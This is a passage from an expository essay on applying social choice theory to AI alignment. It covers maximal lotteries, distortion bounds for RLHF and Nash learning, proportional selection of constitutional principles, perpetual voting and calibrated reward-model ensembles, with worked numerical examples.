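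Drawing one constitution by lot for everybody avoids this. When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority will prefer some other draft whichever one is chosen, so that is not an objection to the lottery in particular. A stronger objection is that a developer who dislikes the result can find a reason to draw again, so the draw has to be public and final. The developer also has to make the draw before training, because drawing a new draft for each training comparison would fit a single reward model to a mixture of labels and bring back the pooling that the vote was supposed to replace.

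A single public draw therefore seems defensible as a way to break a cycle, and maximal lotteries use chance for little else. Random dictatorship, by contrast, leaves the result to chance even when one draft beats all the others. (Lotteries can also serve to give minorities proportional influence, which is a separate argument for them.)

### What one comparison cannot reveal

None of the lotteries or majority rules above measures how much people care. With one comparison per rater, an even split looks the same whether all the raters are indifferent or half strongly favour one response and half the other.

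The difference matters to a developer who cares about how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first (2 × 2 against 3 × 1 for two people). With only one comparison per rater, the developer cannot tell which response is which.

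Asking the same rater a second question can help distinguish indifference from strong division. If indifferent raters choose at random each time, about half of them will contradict their first answer, while strongly divided raters will nearly all repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in a population. Asking raters for the best of three responses can also work, and the time they take to answer gives some information about how strong their preferences are. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person.

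### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion measures how much worse a rule can do because of this missing information. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any choice could achieve to the average utility that the rule delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that it may achieve only a third of it.

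With ordinary rankings, every rule that chooses a single winner has a distortion that grows at least with the square of the number of options, and for Borda and all Condorcet-consistent rules it is infinite. Plurality is the best of these rules by this standard, a conclusion few voting theorists would accept. One way to get better bounds is to restrict people's utilities. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of options, so adding duplicate options does not worsen them.

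Another solution is to assume that people choose somewhat randomly, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) does. Each person assigns every option a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η sets how strongly choices respond to differences in utility. At η = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks an option worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in only 62%. The win rate therefore contains some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another.

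The guarantee for maximal lotteries has a short proof. Gölz and colleagues bound the S-shaped curve σ with straight lines to show that x's win rate against y exceeds one half by at most η(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U is average utility, L is 1/4 and ℓ is (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any option, including the one with the highest average utility. So L·U(lottery) − ℓ·U(best) cannot be negative, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ. This equals (η/2)(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η), or about η/2 when η is large.

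A Borda winner only has to do well against the average rival, so the proof for Borda uses the bound twice and gives an upper limit on distortion of (L/ℓ)², about η²/4. Gölz and colleagues also construct cases in which Borda's distortion reaches about η, so its worst case lies between about η and η²/4.

| η | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
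|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better option, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how much better it is. These figures assume unlimited comparisons, and noisier raters would have to supply more of them in practice.

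No rule can improve on the figure for maximal lotteries if each rater makes one comparison. Suppose η = 5 and there are many drafts. A fifth of the citizens value draft A at 1 and every other draft at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other draft at 0.1. A then wins 0.2 × 99.3% + 0.8 × 37.8% of its comparisons, which is almost exactly half, and comparisons between the other drafts are even too. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other drafts, so choosing A is a matter of chance, and with many drafts a rule will almost always choose another. A's average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. If raters make two or more comparisons, an elaborate rule might identify A from the pattern in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for a wide class of rules that includes Borda and maximal lotteries.

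Distortion compares outcomes only by average utility, which can be high even when a group does badly. In the example, the draft with the highest average utility is worthless to four citizens in five, and it ranks first only because the model puts everyone's utilities on one common scale. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem, since the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole and not each group of users.

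### Is RLHF a poor utilitarian?

So far the rule could choose any option, but RLHF limits how far the trained model may drift from the original one. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any such limit, when compared with the best policy within the same limit. RLHF's distortion, however, can grow exponentially with η.

Their construction has three responses, a, b and c. η is 5, and 2.5% of people value b at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1. Almost every comparison in the data involves c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b wins 3.1% of the time, because of its few enthusiasts, and a wins 3.0%, so the reward model scores b above a. If the original model almost never writes c and splits its responses between a and b, the limit on drift keeps c rare. Training then moves nearly all the probability to b, which has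 an average utility of 0.025, although moving it to a would have given 0.195, about eight times as much. At η = 10, in a similar example with two enthusiasts per 10,000 people, the loss is a factor of 500.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who also co-wrote the original paper, replied in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the original model writes. In the example, c dominates the data but hardly ever appears in the model's output. If the developer had sampled the comparisons from the original model, most would have been between a and b, and a would have won 71% of them.

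Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps the size of the reward. They find that in a representative case the distortion grows in proportion to ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the original model's output. With no mismatch between these frequencies, the distortion is of order η, which matches the best possible rate up to a constant. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left the case of no mismatch open, so their results do not contradict those of Oko and colleagues, in which the distortion grows with the mismatch allowed.

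Which result applies depends on where a developer gets the comparisons. Responses sampled from the model about to be trained should keep the mismatch small, but a public dataset of other models' responses might not. The choice of responses still matters if the developer skips the reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, also maximises a Borda count, and that its best policy depends on how the developer samples responses, even with unlimited data.

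## Proportional selection of a list of principles

Every rule so far picks one outcome for everybody, and people who wanted something else get nothing unless a lottery selects their choice. But a constitution is a list of principles, so a developer can divide the places on it among groups of citizens. Suppose 100 citizens choose five principles from a longer pool, and each marks every principle they approve of. Sixty citizens approve of one set of five, and the other 40 approve of a different five. If the developer takes the five principles with the most marks, the majority's set fills the whole list, because its principles have 60 marks each and the minority's have 40.

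Choosing a fixed number of principles resembles electing a committee, and voting theorists have worked out how many committee seats a group of voters is entitled to and which voting rules guarantee them. Their results apply to principles only if a place on the list is worth about as much as a committee seat, which is doubtful.

### What a group can claim

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) starts from the idea that with n voters and k places, any n/k voters (here 20) who agree on something deserve one place. A list provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some principle in common includes at least one voter who approves something on the list.

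The all-majority list fails this test, but the test is weak. A list with four principles from one group and one from the other would pass, whichever group had the four. Extended justified representation is stricter. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ principles, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more principles on the list. The 60 citizens can therefore claim three principles and the 40 can claim two, so only a list with three majority principles and two minority principles passes.

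Both conditions protect a group only if its members all approve at least one principle in common. If each of the 40 citizens had marked a different principle, neither condition would guarantee them a place on the list, however much they all disliked the majority's block.

### Two rules that deliver these claims

Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in the nineteenth century, scores each possible list of principles. A voter who approves j of the principles on a list adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j points to its score, and the list with the highest total wins.

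| Majority and minority principles | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 and 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 and 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 and 3 | 90 | 73.3 | 163.3 |

Three and two wins because a fourth majority principle adds only 60/4 = 15 points, while a second minority principle adds 40/2 = 20.

Aziz and colleagues prove that this rule always provides extended justified representation. Their argument for the simpler condition starts by supposing that 20 of the 100 citizens agree on a principle P but approve nothing on the winning list. Removing a principle from the list lowers the score by 1/j points for each citizen who approves it, where j is the number of principles on the list that the citizen approves. Across all five principles, these losses add up to at most one point for each of the other 80 citizens, or 80 points in total.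 At least one principle can therefore be removed with a loss of 16 points or less. Adding P in its place would gain at least 20 points, so the original list did not have the highest score.

The drawback is that nobody knows a fast way to find the winning list in every large case. A computer can easily check all 15,504 ways of choosing five principles from twenty, but it can't check every way of choosing 50 from a thousand. Thiele also proposed a shortcut, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. It builds the list one principle at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most. The shortcut also gives three and two here, but Aziz and colleagues report that it can violate even simple justified representation once a list has six or more places. Other fast methods do better, and *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) presents one with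 the stronger guarantee.

The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron described in 2020, is also fast and provides the same guarantee. Each citizen gets a budget of 1, and each principle costs n/k, here 20. A principle's supporters split its price equally, except that anyone who runs short pays whatever they have left. Each round, the method selects the principle with the lowest price per supporter, and it stops when no remaining principle has supporters who can afford it. Each of the 60 citizens pays a third of their budget for each of three principles, and each of the 40 pays half for each of two. With 50 citizens on each side, each group would buy two principles and have 10 left over, so the developer would need another rule to fill the fifth place.

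Principles that everybody supports complicate the picture. Suppose all 100 citizens also approve a ban on helping with bomb-making. The best list under proportional approval voting then contains the ban, three majority principles and one minority principle, with 185 points. The minority has given up one of its own two principles for something that everyone wanted anyway. (A citizen can sometimes gain by not marking a principle that is sure to pass, so proportional rules don't always reward honesty.)

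### Do two principles in five bring two fifths of the influence?

Two members of a five-person committee have two of the five votes on every question, but principles don't vote, so their influence depends on how the developer uses the list in training. Conitzer and colleagues describe the revision stage of constitutional AI as repeated sampling from the list. If two of five principles come from the minority and each principle is equally likely to be drawn, a minority principle will guide the final revision 40% of the time.

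The analogy with a committee is strongest here, but it covers only how often the developer draws a principle, not how much effect the principle has. Suppose the minority's two principles deal with religion and medical advice, which come up in 5% of conversations. Drawing them for the other 95% has little effect, whereas a majority principle about honesty applies almost everywhere. The minority might do better with one broad principle than with two narrow ones.

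The comparison stage is even less predictable because the second model receives several principles at once. If the developer gives it two of the five principles at a time, three of the ten possible pairs contain only majority principles, one contains only minority principles and six contain one of each. In those six cases, the citizens' votes don't settle whether the majority or the minority principle prevails.

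There is little direct evidence on how the make-up of a list affects a trained model. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, trained models on two quite different constitutions and found little difference on standard benchmarks, although one model consistently emphasised ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. If the effects of replacing an entire constitution are this hard to measure, nobody can yet say how much a single principle affects a model. Proportional selection guarantees the minority two fifths of the text, but its influence on the model's behaviour could be much larger or smaller than that.

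Principles can also contradict each other. Committee members who disagree can settle each question by a vote, but a list of principles has no such way to resolve a conflict. If the majority wants medical questions answered directly and the minority wants users sent to a doctor, proportional approval voting can put both principles on the list, because its score ignores whether they are compatible. Proportional rules are especially prone to this because they reserve places for groups that disagree.

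One remedy is to rank the principles, so that the higher one prevails in a conflict. Most rules for combining rankings would adopt the majority's order, but Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, offers a proportional alternative. He treats a ranking as a committee whose members are pairwise comparisons that cannot form a cycle. The final ranking must agree with each bloc of identical ballots on a share of the comparisons equal to the bloc's share of the ballots. Five principles make ten pairs, so if the 60 and the 40 have exactly opposite priorities, the final ranking must match the majority on six pairs and the minority on four. Putting the minority's top priority first and then following the majority's order achieves this. Lederer's rule repeatedly gives the next place to the Borda winner among the remaining options, then reduces the weight of each ballot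 according to how much it contributed to that win. A ranking can therefore be both proportional and consistent, though one of the four pairs that the minority wins may matter far more than another.

### How consistent people can agree on an inconsistent list

A list can contradict itself even if nobody who voted on it holds contradictory views. Suppose three panel members are deciding whether a chatbot should state drug doses. They all agree that it should if and only if users benefit from the information and the chatbot's figures are reliable.

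| | Do users benefit? | Are the figures reliable? | Should it state doses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. As with the majority cycle among the 23 citizens, this happens because a different majority wins each vote.

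The panel could vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, but the chatbot would then state doses even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. Or the panel could vote only on the conclusion. That would settle whether the chatbot states doses, but it would leave no agreed reasons to apply to the next question, such as whether two drugs are safe together. This is a serious loss for a constitution, because the model has to extend the constitution's principles to cases nobody voted on. An editor could remove contradictions after the vote, but would then be choosing which group's principle to drop. Voting on whole drafts avoids the problem as long as each draft is consistent.

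### Keeping only what every group supports

Contradictions are less likely if the list contains only principles that all sides accept. Under consensus selection, the organisers sort participants into opinion groups, usually by how they voted, and keep a principle only if it has enough support in every group.

In the 60/40 example, neither block supports any of the other's principles, so consensus selection would leave the list empty, or with only the ban on bomb-making if that were an option. The minority could veto everything the majority wants, but it would lose the two principles that a proportional rule would have given it, and the majority would lose its three. With an empty list, the model keeps whatever behaviour its earlier training or its developer gave it, so the outcome is not neutral.

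The two approaches also treat small minorities differently. Under proportional selection, ten citizens out of 100 are too few to claim a place on a list of five, but they could claim one on a list of ten. Under consensus selection, the result depends on whether the organisers count the ten as a separate group. If they do, ten people can block what the other 90 want. If the ten are counted among the 60, a principle that all ten reject can still pass with the support of the other 50. Consensus selection therefore seems better suited to a short list of firm limits, which everyone should be able to accept, than to questions on which a minority wants the model to act differently.

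Bell and colleagues combine the two approaches. They used a language model to split people's written statements of values into separate principles, and grouped similar principles with a clustering method meant to keep every value group represented. They scored a summary of each cluster by how close it was to the centre of all the principles, as a "soft proxy for consensus". This scoring may undo the representation that the clustering was meant to protect, because a distinctive minority's principles tend to lie far from the centre. In a survey, participants preferred the resulting constitution to one that a language model had inferred from pairwise comparisons alone. But the two constitutions also drew on different kinds of input, so the survey is weak evidence about the selection rule.

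### A language model as drafter

Participants can write the principles they vote on, as they did in Anthropic's public constitution exercise, or a language model can write them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write statements and predict how each participant would rate them, and a proportional rule to decide which statements to keep.

With 100 participants and five statements, the process first compares the statements by their 20th-highest rating, which is the lowest rating among the 20 people who like a statement most. It selects the statement that scores highest on this measure, sets aside that statement's 20 supporters, and repeats with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

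Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list, or slate, satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. It requires that participants can be assigned to statements, in numbers as equal as possible, so that no group of n/k or more people would all rate the same other statement at or above some level θ while all rating their own statements below θ. To see why the process guarantees this, suppose there were such a group of 20, and consider its first member to leave. The whole group was still waiting just before then, so the process could have chosen a statement that 20 people rated at θ or higher, and it must have chosen one that did at least as well. The member who left therefore rated their own statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated theirs below θ.

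The proof covers every statement that anyone could write, but it assumes that the language model writes and predicts perfectly. In practice, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-4o was also poor at finding like-minded groups, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm instead.

The researchers tried the process in August 2024 with 100 US residents, who wrote about abortion policy. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from the same answers in a single step. For each set of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

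| | Proportional process | Single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

A violation would need a group of 20, so neither slate came close to one, although the test considered only the other slate's statements as alternatives. The proportional process did slightly better on every measure. Most of the 84% seems to reflect how well a language model can summarise opinion, with or without a proportional rule.

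Fish and colleagues intended each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because they expected statements about single aspects to end up vague and inoffensive. On AI values, five such statements would be more like five rival constitutions than one constitution with five principles. A developer could put them to a single-winner vote. The drafts to choose from would then be more representative, but only one would win. As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants also vote on one another's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

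Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements, and each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the participants. In their example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side would satisfy ordinary justified representation, but their rule gives the nine people nine tenths of the words. Using comments from 41 contributors to an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a limit of 164 words, their system scored 3.54 out of 6, against 3.06 for GPT-4o given the same comments in one prompt. GPT-4o, rather than residents, gave both scores. Word counts are a reasonable measure of a reader's attention, but a four-word prohibition in a constitution can matter more than a long paragraph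 about tone.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

Another way to represent a divided public is to keep a small number of complete rankings. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to replace n rankings with k rankings that represent them fairly, so that a developer could, for example, train k reward models instead of one for every person. They propose three conditions, each of which must hold for every whole number t from 1 to k:

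- Positional proportionality: if at least t × n/k voters place an option in their top ℓ, at least t of the output rankings do too.
- Pairwise proportionality: if at least t × n/k voters rank x above y, at least t of the output rankings do too.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least t × n/k voters rank the same set of options above all others, in any order, at least t of the output rankings do too.

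Suppose a developer wants to compress the 23 citizens' rankings of drafts A, B and C into three rankings. Since 23/3 is about 7.7, any eight citizens can claim one ranking. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB satisfy all three conditions. Eight citizens put A first, as ABC does, and nine put B first, as BCA does. Another set of eight have A and C as their top two in some order, as CAB does. Across the three rankings, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. They therefore also reproduce the majority cycle, which no single ranking could do.

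Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions can each always be achieved, and that a computer can quickly find rankings that achieve either one. Pairwise proportionality can fail whenever k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2. Their basic counterexample reduces four rankings to two but needs 24 options, and an exhaustive search found no failures of this kind with up to seven options, so the problem may be rare when people rank a handful of drafts. If all voters' preferences fit a single scale, such as permissive to cautious, some set of k rankings always satisfies all three conditions at once.

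These results require complete rankings, but raters often supply only a few comparisons each. It is also unclear how to turn the output rankings into reward models that a developer can train. Each output ranking is at least internally consistent, unlike a list that mixes the principles of opposing groups. But the rankings contradict one another, so a developer with only one model still has to decide how much influence each should have.

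## Proportional influence on a single model

The places on a list of principles can be divided among groups, but it isn't obvious what a group's fair share of a single model would be. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 borderline medical questions a month. On each one, the same 60 citizens want it to answer directly and the same 40 want it to refer the user to a doctor. A majority vote gives the 60 their way on all 100 questions.

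The developer could give the 40 a share of influence in at least four ways. The chatbot could pick its response at random, with a 40% chance of a referral. It could follow a fixed rotation, answering 60 out of every 100 questions directly and referring the user on the other 40. It could show both responses every time. Or it could give a mixed answer, such as a usual dose range with advice to check with a doctor first.

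The 40 may not care equally about every question. The last column of the table is for the case where they care only about 30 questions on drug doses and are happy with either response to the other 70.

| Method | If the groups disagree on all 100 | What the 40 get if they care about only 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | About 60 direct answers and 40 referrals | About 12 referrals on the 30 questions |
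| Taking turns | Exactly 60 direct answers and 40 referrals | 0, 12 or 30 referrals, depending on the rule and the ballots |
| Both answers shown | Both responses, 100 times | Both responses, 30 times |
| Mixed answers | 100 compromises, closer to what the 60 want | 30 such compromises |

With random answers, the number of referrals varies from month to month, usually between 30 and 50. A cautious user still gets a direct answer to three questions in five, because the draw ignores who is asking. Showing both responses fails if one group objects to the other's response being available at all. If the 40 who prefer referrals don't want the chatbot to state doses, a reply with both the dose and a referral gives the majority everything it wanted. Mixed answers need a middle ground, and one such as a dose range may satisfy neither side.

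### Taking turns

Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, the study of long series of votes by the same people, in 2020. In the version in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), voters mark every option they approve of in each round, and the rule picks a winner using the current ballots and the record of earlier rounds.

*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a simple rule of Lackner's. Each voter has a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of earlier decisions that the voter approved of, and the option with the most total weight wins. In the first round, direct answers win by 60 to 40. Each of the 60 voters then has a weight of one half, so referrals win the second round by 40 to 30. Direct answers win the third by 30 to 20. After five rounds, direct answers have won three and referrals two,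 and after 100 rounds they have won 60 and 40. When voters always back the same single option, as here, choosing the winners is equivalent to apportioning seats among parties. Lackner and Maly (2021) use this case to compare rules in *Perpetual Voting*.

Most people's preferences vary more than this. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) therefore also protects groups that agree only some of the time. If a share α of the voters agree in a share β of the rounds, they can claim a share αβ of the decisions. The 40 citizens who agree on 30 questions can claim 0.4 × 30 = 12. No rule could always guarantee them more, because the other 60 might care about the same 30 questions.

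This guarantee has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one requires at least one member of the group to approve each decision that counts towards the claim, but it can be a different member each time. The stronger one, as in extended justified representation, requires a single member to approve that many decisions. Proportional approval voting meets the stronger version but needs every ballot for every round in advance. A chatbot's developer doesn't know next month's questions, so a rule that works round by round is more useful. Chandak and colleagues prove that one such rule, adapted from a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing Sweden's parliament, meets the weaker version. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among the voters who approve the decision. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible,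 which favours voters who have won little so far. It can still give the members of a group less than their share. In an example with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters who agree in every round could claim six decisions, but each of them approves only five.

Twelve referrals are a minimum, and the actual number depends heavily on how the ballots record indifference. If the 40 leave their ballots blank on the 70 questions they don't care about, proportional approval voting gives them all 30 dose questions, since even the thirtieth adds 40/30 = 1.33 points for them and takes only 60/71 = 0.85 from the majority. If they instead mark both responses to those 70 questions because they are happy with either, they count as having already won 70 times. A single dose question would then add 40/71 = 0.56 points for them and take 60/100 = 0.60 from the majority, so they get none.

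That seems perverse, and Lackner proposed a condition that rules it out, called independence of uncontroversial decisions. It requires that a round in which some option satisfies everyone not affect any other round. The 30 dose questions are then treated as a separate series, and a proportional rule decides twelve of them in favor of the group of 40. The rule still treats all decisions as equally important, although twelve referrals about vitamins matter much less than twelve about opioids, and approval ballots do not record that difference.

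### Estimating group shares from comparisons

For a model to answer at random in proportion to the size of each group, its developer has to know those sizes. Pairwise comparisons don't show them directly, and training with RLHF or Nash learning discards much of the information the comparisons do contain. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, either method trains the model to give that response every time, unless a penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this.

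*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a requirement called population-proportional alignment. An option's probability must be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is above zero and may depend on the profile. If α is 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly. Random dictatorship achieves this, but it requires people's first choices, which can't be determined from pairwise totals.

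However, the totals do limit how many first places each draft can have. Only eight of the 23 citizens prefer draft A to draft C, and everyone who ranks A first must be among them, so A has at most eight first places. The same reasoning, applied to the worst contests for B and C, gives B at most 11 and C at most 10. The algorithm makes each draft's probability proportional to its limit.

| Draft | Actual first places | Upper limit | Probability |
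|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (35%) | 8 | 8/29 (28%) |
| B | 9 (39%) | 11 | 11/29 (38%) |
| C | 6 (26%) | 10 | 10/29 (34%) |

The limits add up to 29 for 23 citizens, so every draft gets at least 23/29, or 79%, of its share. A gets exactly this minimum. The developer can work out this guarantee from the comparisons alone. With only two options, the limits equal the true shares, and the medical chatbot would give direct answers 60% of the time and referrals 40%.

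With more options, the guarantee can become very weak. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on pairwise totals can guarantee every option more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of options. With twenty responses, that is a tenth. Adding a copy of B that citizens like equally well also distorts the result. Both versions have a limit of 11, and together they get 22/40, or 55%, up from 38%. The requirement also counts only first choices, so it gives raters little protection when a model can word an answer in thousands of ways and each rater has a different favourite.

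A second requirement, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the algorithm, the probability of a group's favourite can rise at most to the midpoint between the group's true share and 100%, which is 70% for a group with a 40% share. This limit is loose, but RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit.

A proportional policy can't always choose the Condorcet winner, because other people's favourites must keep some chance. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards the option that does best in its worst head-to-head contest. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Policies from RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film in 78% and 77% of comparisons, but gave at least one group's favourite no chance. The fully proportional policy won only 60%, but gave the worst-served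 group's favourite 49% of its proportional share.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on simulated preferences about the style of its responses. The worst-served group got 50% of its share, against 38% with direct preference optimization, and the win rate fell by less than one percentage point. For preferences about the level of expertise, the worst-served group's percentage rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and judged which group each response suited, so these results are weak evidence about real users.

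### Several reward models in one ensemble

Drawing each answer separately can make a chatbot incoherent, cautious on one question and permissive on the next. A developer can instead train several reward models, each with a consistent outlook, and weight them to match the population. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would meet this condition for the medical questions.

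The raters don't have to identify themselves or belong to known groups. But then you can't tell from the data whether the same 40 people wanted a referral every time or a different 40 each time, so many ensembles fit it equally well.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is large. If k raters are drawn at random and each is given a reward model that reproduces their choices, then for any pair of responses, the expected squared gap between the sample's split and the population's split is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters it is at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each to correct the error that remains. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the raters' splits on new prompts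 better than any single reward model could if it always chose the response it ranked higher, and improvements tapered off at about six models.

The developer can then sample one of the resulting policies for each answer, show all the policies' answers together, or merge those answers into a consensus statement. So calibration determines how much weight each outlook has in the ensemble, but not which of the four kinds of influence it gets.

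### One scoring rule for every decision

Some developers will want a single fixed rule that anybody can inspect. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask in *The End Justifies the Mean* whether such a rule can be proportional. As in linear social choice, each type of voter has its own weights for the features of an item, such as a model response. The developer must choose one set of weights and use it to rank every future batch of items. The rule is proportional if each type that makes up a share α of the voters agrees with its rankings on at least a share α of item pairs, on average over many batches.

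The usual method, averaging everyone's weights, can fail completely to give a minority proportional influence. If 60 citizens give directness a weight of 1 and 40 give it −1, the average is 0.2. A model with that weight ranks responses exactly as the majority does, so the 40 disagree with every comparison.

Baharav and colleagues instead average the directions in which voters' weights point in the space of features. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' directions. If the differences between items point in all directions equally often, two types whose weights are φ degrees apart agree on a share 1 − φ/180 of pairs. A type that makes up a share α of voters therefore gets proportional influence, meaning agreement on at least a share α of pairs, if the collective direction is within (1 − α) × 180 degrees of its own. The limit is 72°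 for a type with 60% of voters and 108° for one with 40%.

If the two groups' directions are 150° apart, the angular mean is 60° from the majority's direction and 90° from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 67% of its comparisons and the minority with 50%. The ordinary average is 38° from the majority's direction and 112° from the minority's, so the minority agrees with only 38% of its comparisons, just under the 40% that proportionality requires.

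A proof by contradiction shows that the angular mean always stays within these limits. Suppose it were 118° from the minority, ten degrees too far. Rotating it another 144° directly away from them (360° times their share) takes it past the point opposite them, to 98° away on the other side. On a sphere, the third side of a triangle is never longer than in a flat triangle with the same two sides and angle, which limits how far the rotation can take the direction from everyone else. Because the original direction was assumed to be a minimum, the terms of that limit that depend on where the other voters are cancel out. The weighted sum therefore falls by at least 4 × 0.4 × 180 × 10 = 2,880 square degrees, so the original direction wasn't a minimum. The same steps work for any number of types and features.

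A guarantee of 40% agreement is weak, because a ranking made by tossing coins would agree with each citizen on half the pairs on average. The theorem also applies to each type separately. If the 40 citizens all have slightly different weights, each is a type with a 1% share and is guaranteed agreement on only 1% of pairs.

The angular mean has a stranger problem when two groups are exact opposites. It then gives a weight of 0.31 to directness and 0.95 to something neither group cares about, such as the length of the response. The model's choices match the majority's preferences in 60% of comparisons and the minority's in 40%, as required, but only because length decides most of them, so the rule is in effect a lottery.

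A fixed rule also can't adjust within a batch, whereas perpetual voting rules keep a record and compensate groups that have been losing. With three or more items per batch, no fixed weights can always give even the worst-served type in each batch its share on average, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. When the shares come to whole numbers of pairs, Lederer's proportional ranking rule can do this because it combines the voters' rankings anew for each batch.

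The choice of method made almost no difference on real data. Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on people's judgements about accidents involving self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations. Voters' weights were similar enough that every method gave everyone far more than their share, and the angular mean and the ordinary average were never more than about 1.2° apart. The methods' results differed clearly only when the researchers kept just the two features in each dataset that divided voters most. The ordinary average then gave the worst-served voter 0.3 and 0.4 of their share in two of the three datasets, while the angular mean gave the worst-served voter at least 1.9 times their share in all three. It is unknown whether disagreements about chatbots are this sharp.

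### Should every value get its share?

Suppose two in 100 citizens want the chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. A model that answered in proportion to citizens' views would grant two of every 100 such requests, and refusing the other 98 would not undo the harm. A rule against giving these instructions protects people only if the model applies it every time.

One response is to drop extreme outlooks before using an ensemble. Halpern and colleagues score each reward model by how often it disagrees with a random rater about a random pair, and show that removing the worst outliers need not reduce calibration much. This would not remove an ordinary minority's model. In the 60/40 case, the minority's model disagrees with a random citizen 60% of the time and the majority's 40%, while an outlier in their theorem must score more than twice the lowest possible score, which here is over 80%. But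 the score is an average over all prompts, so a reward model with conventional views on everything except explosives would have a low score and stay in the ensemble.

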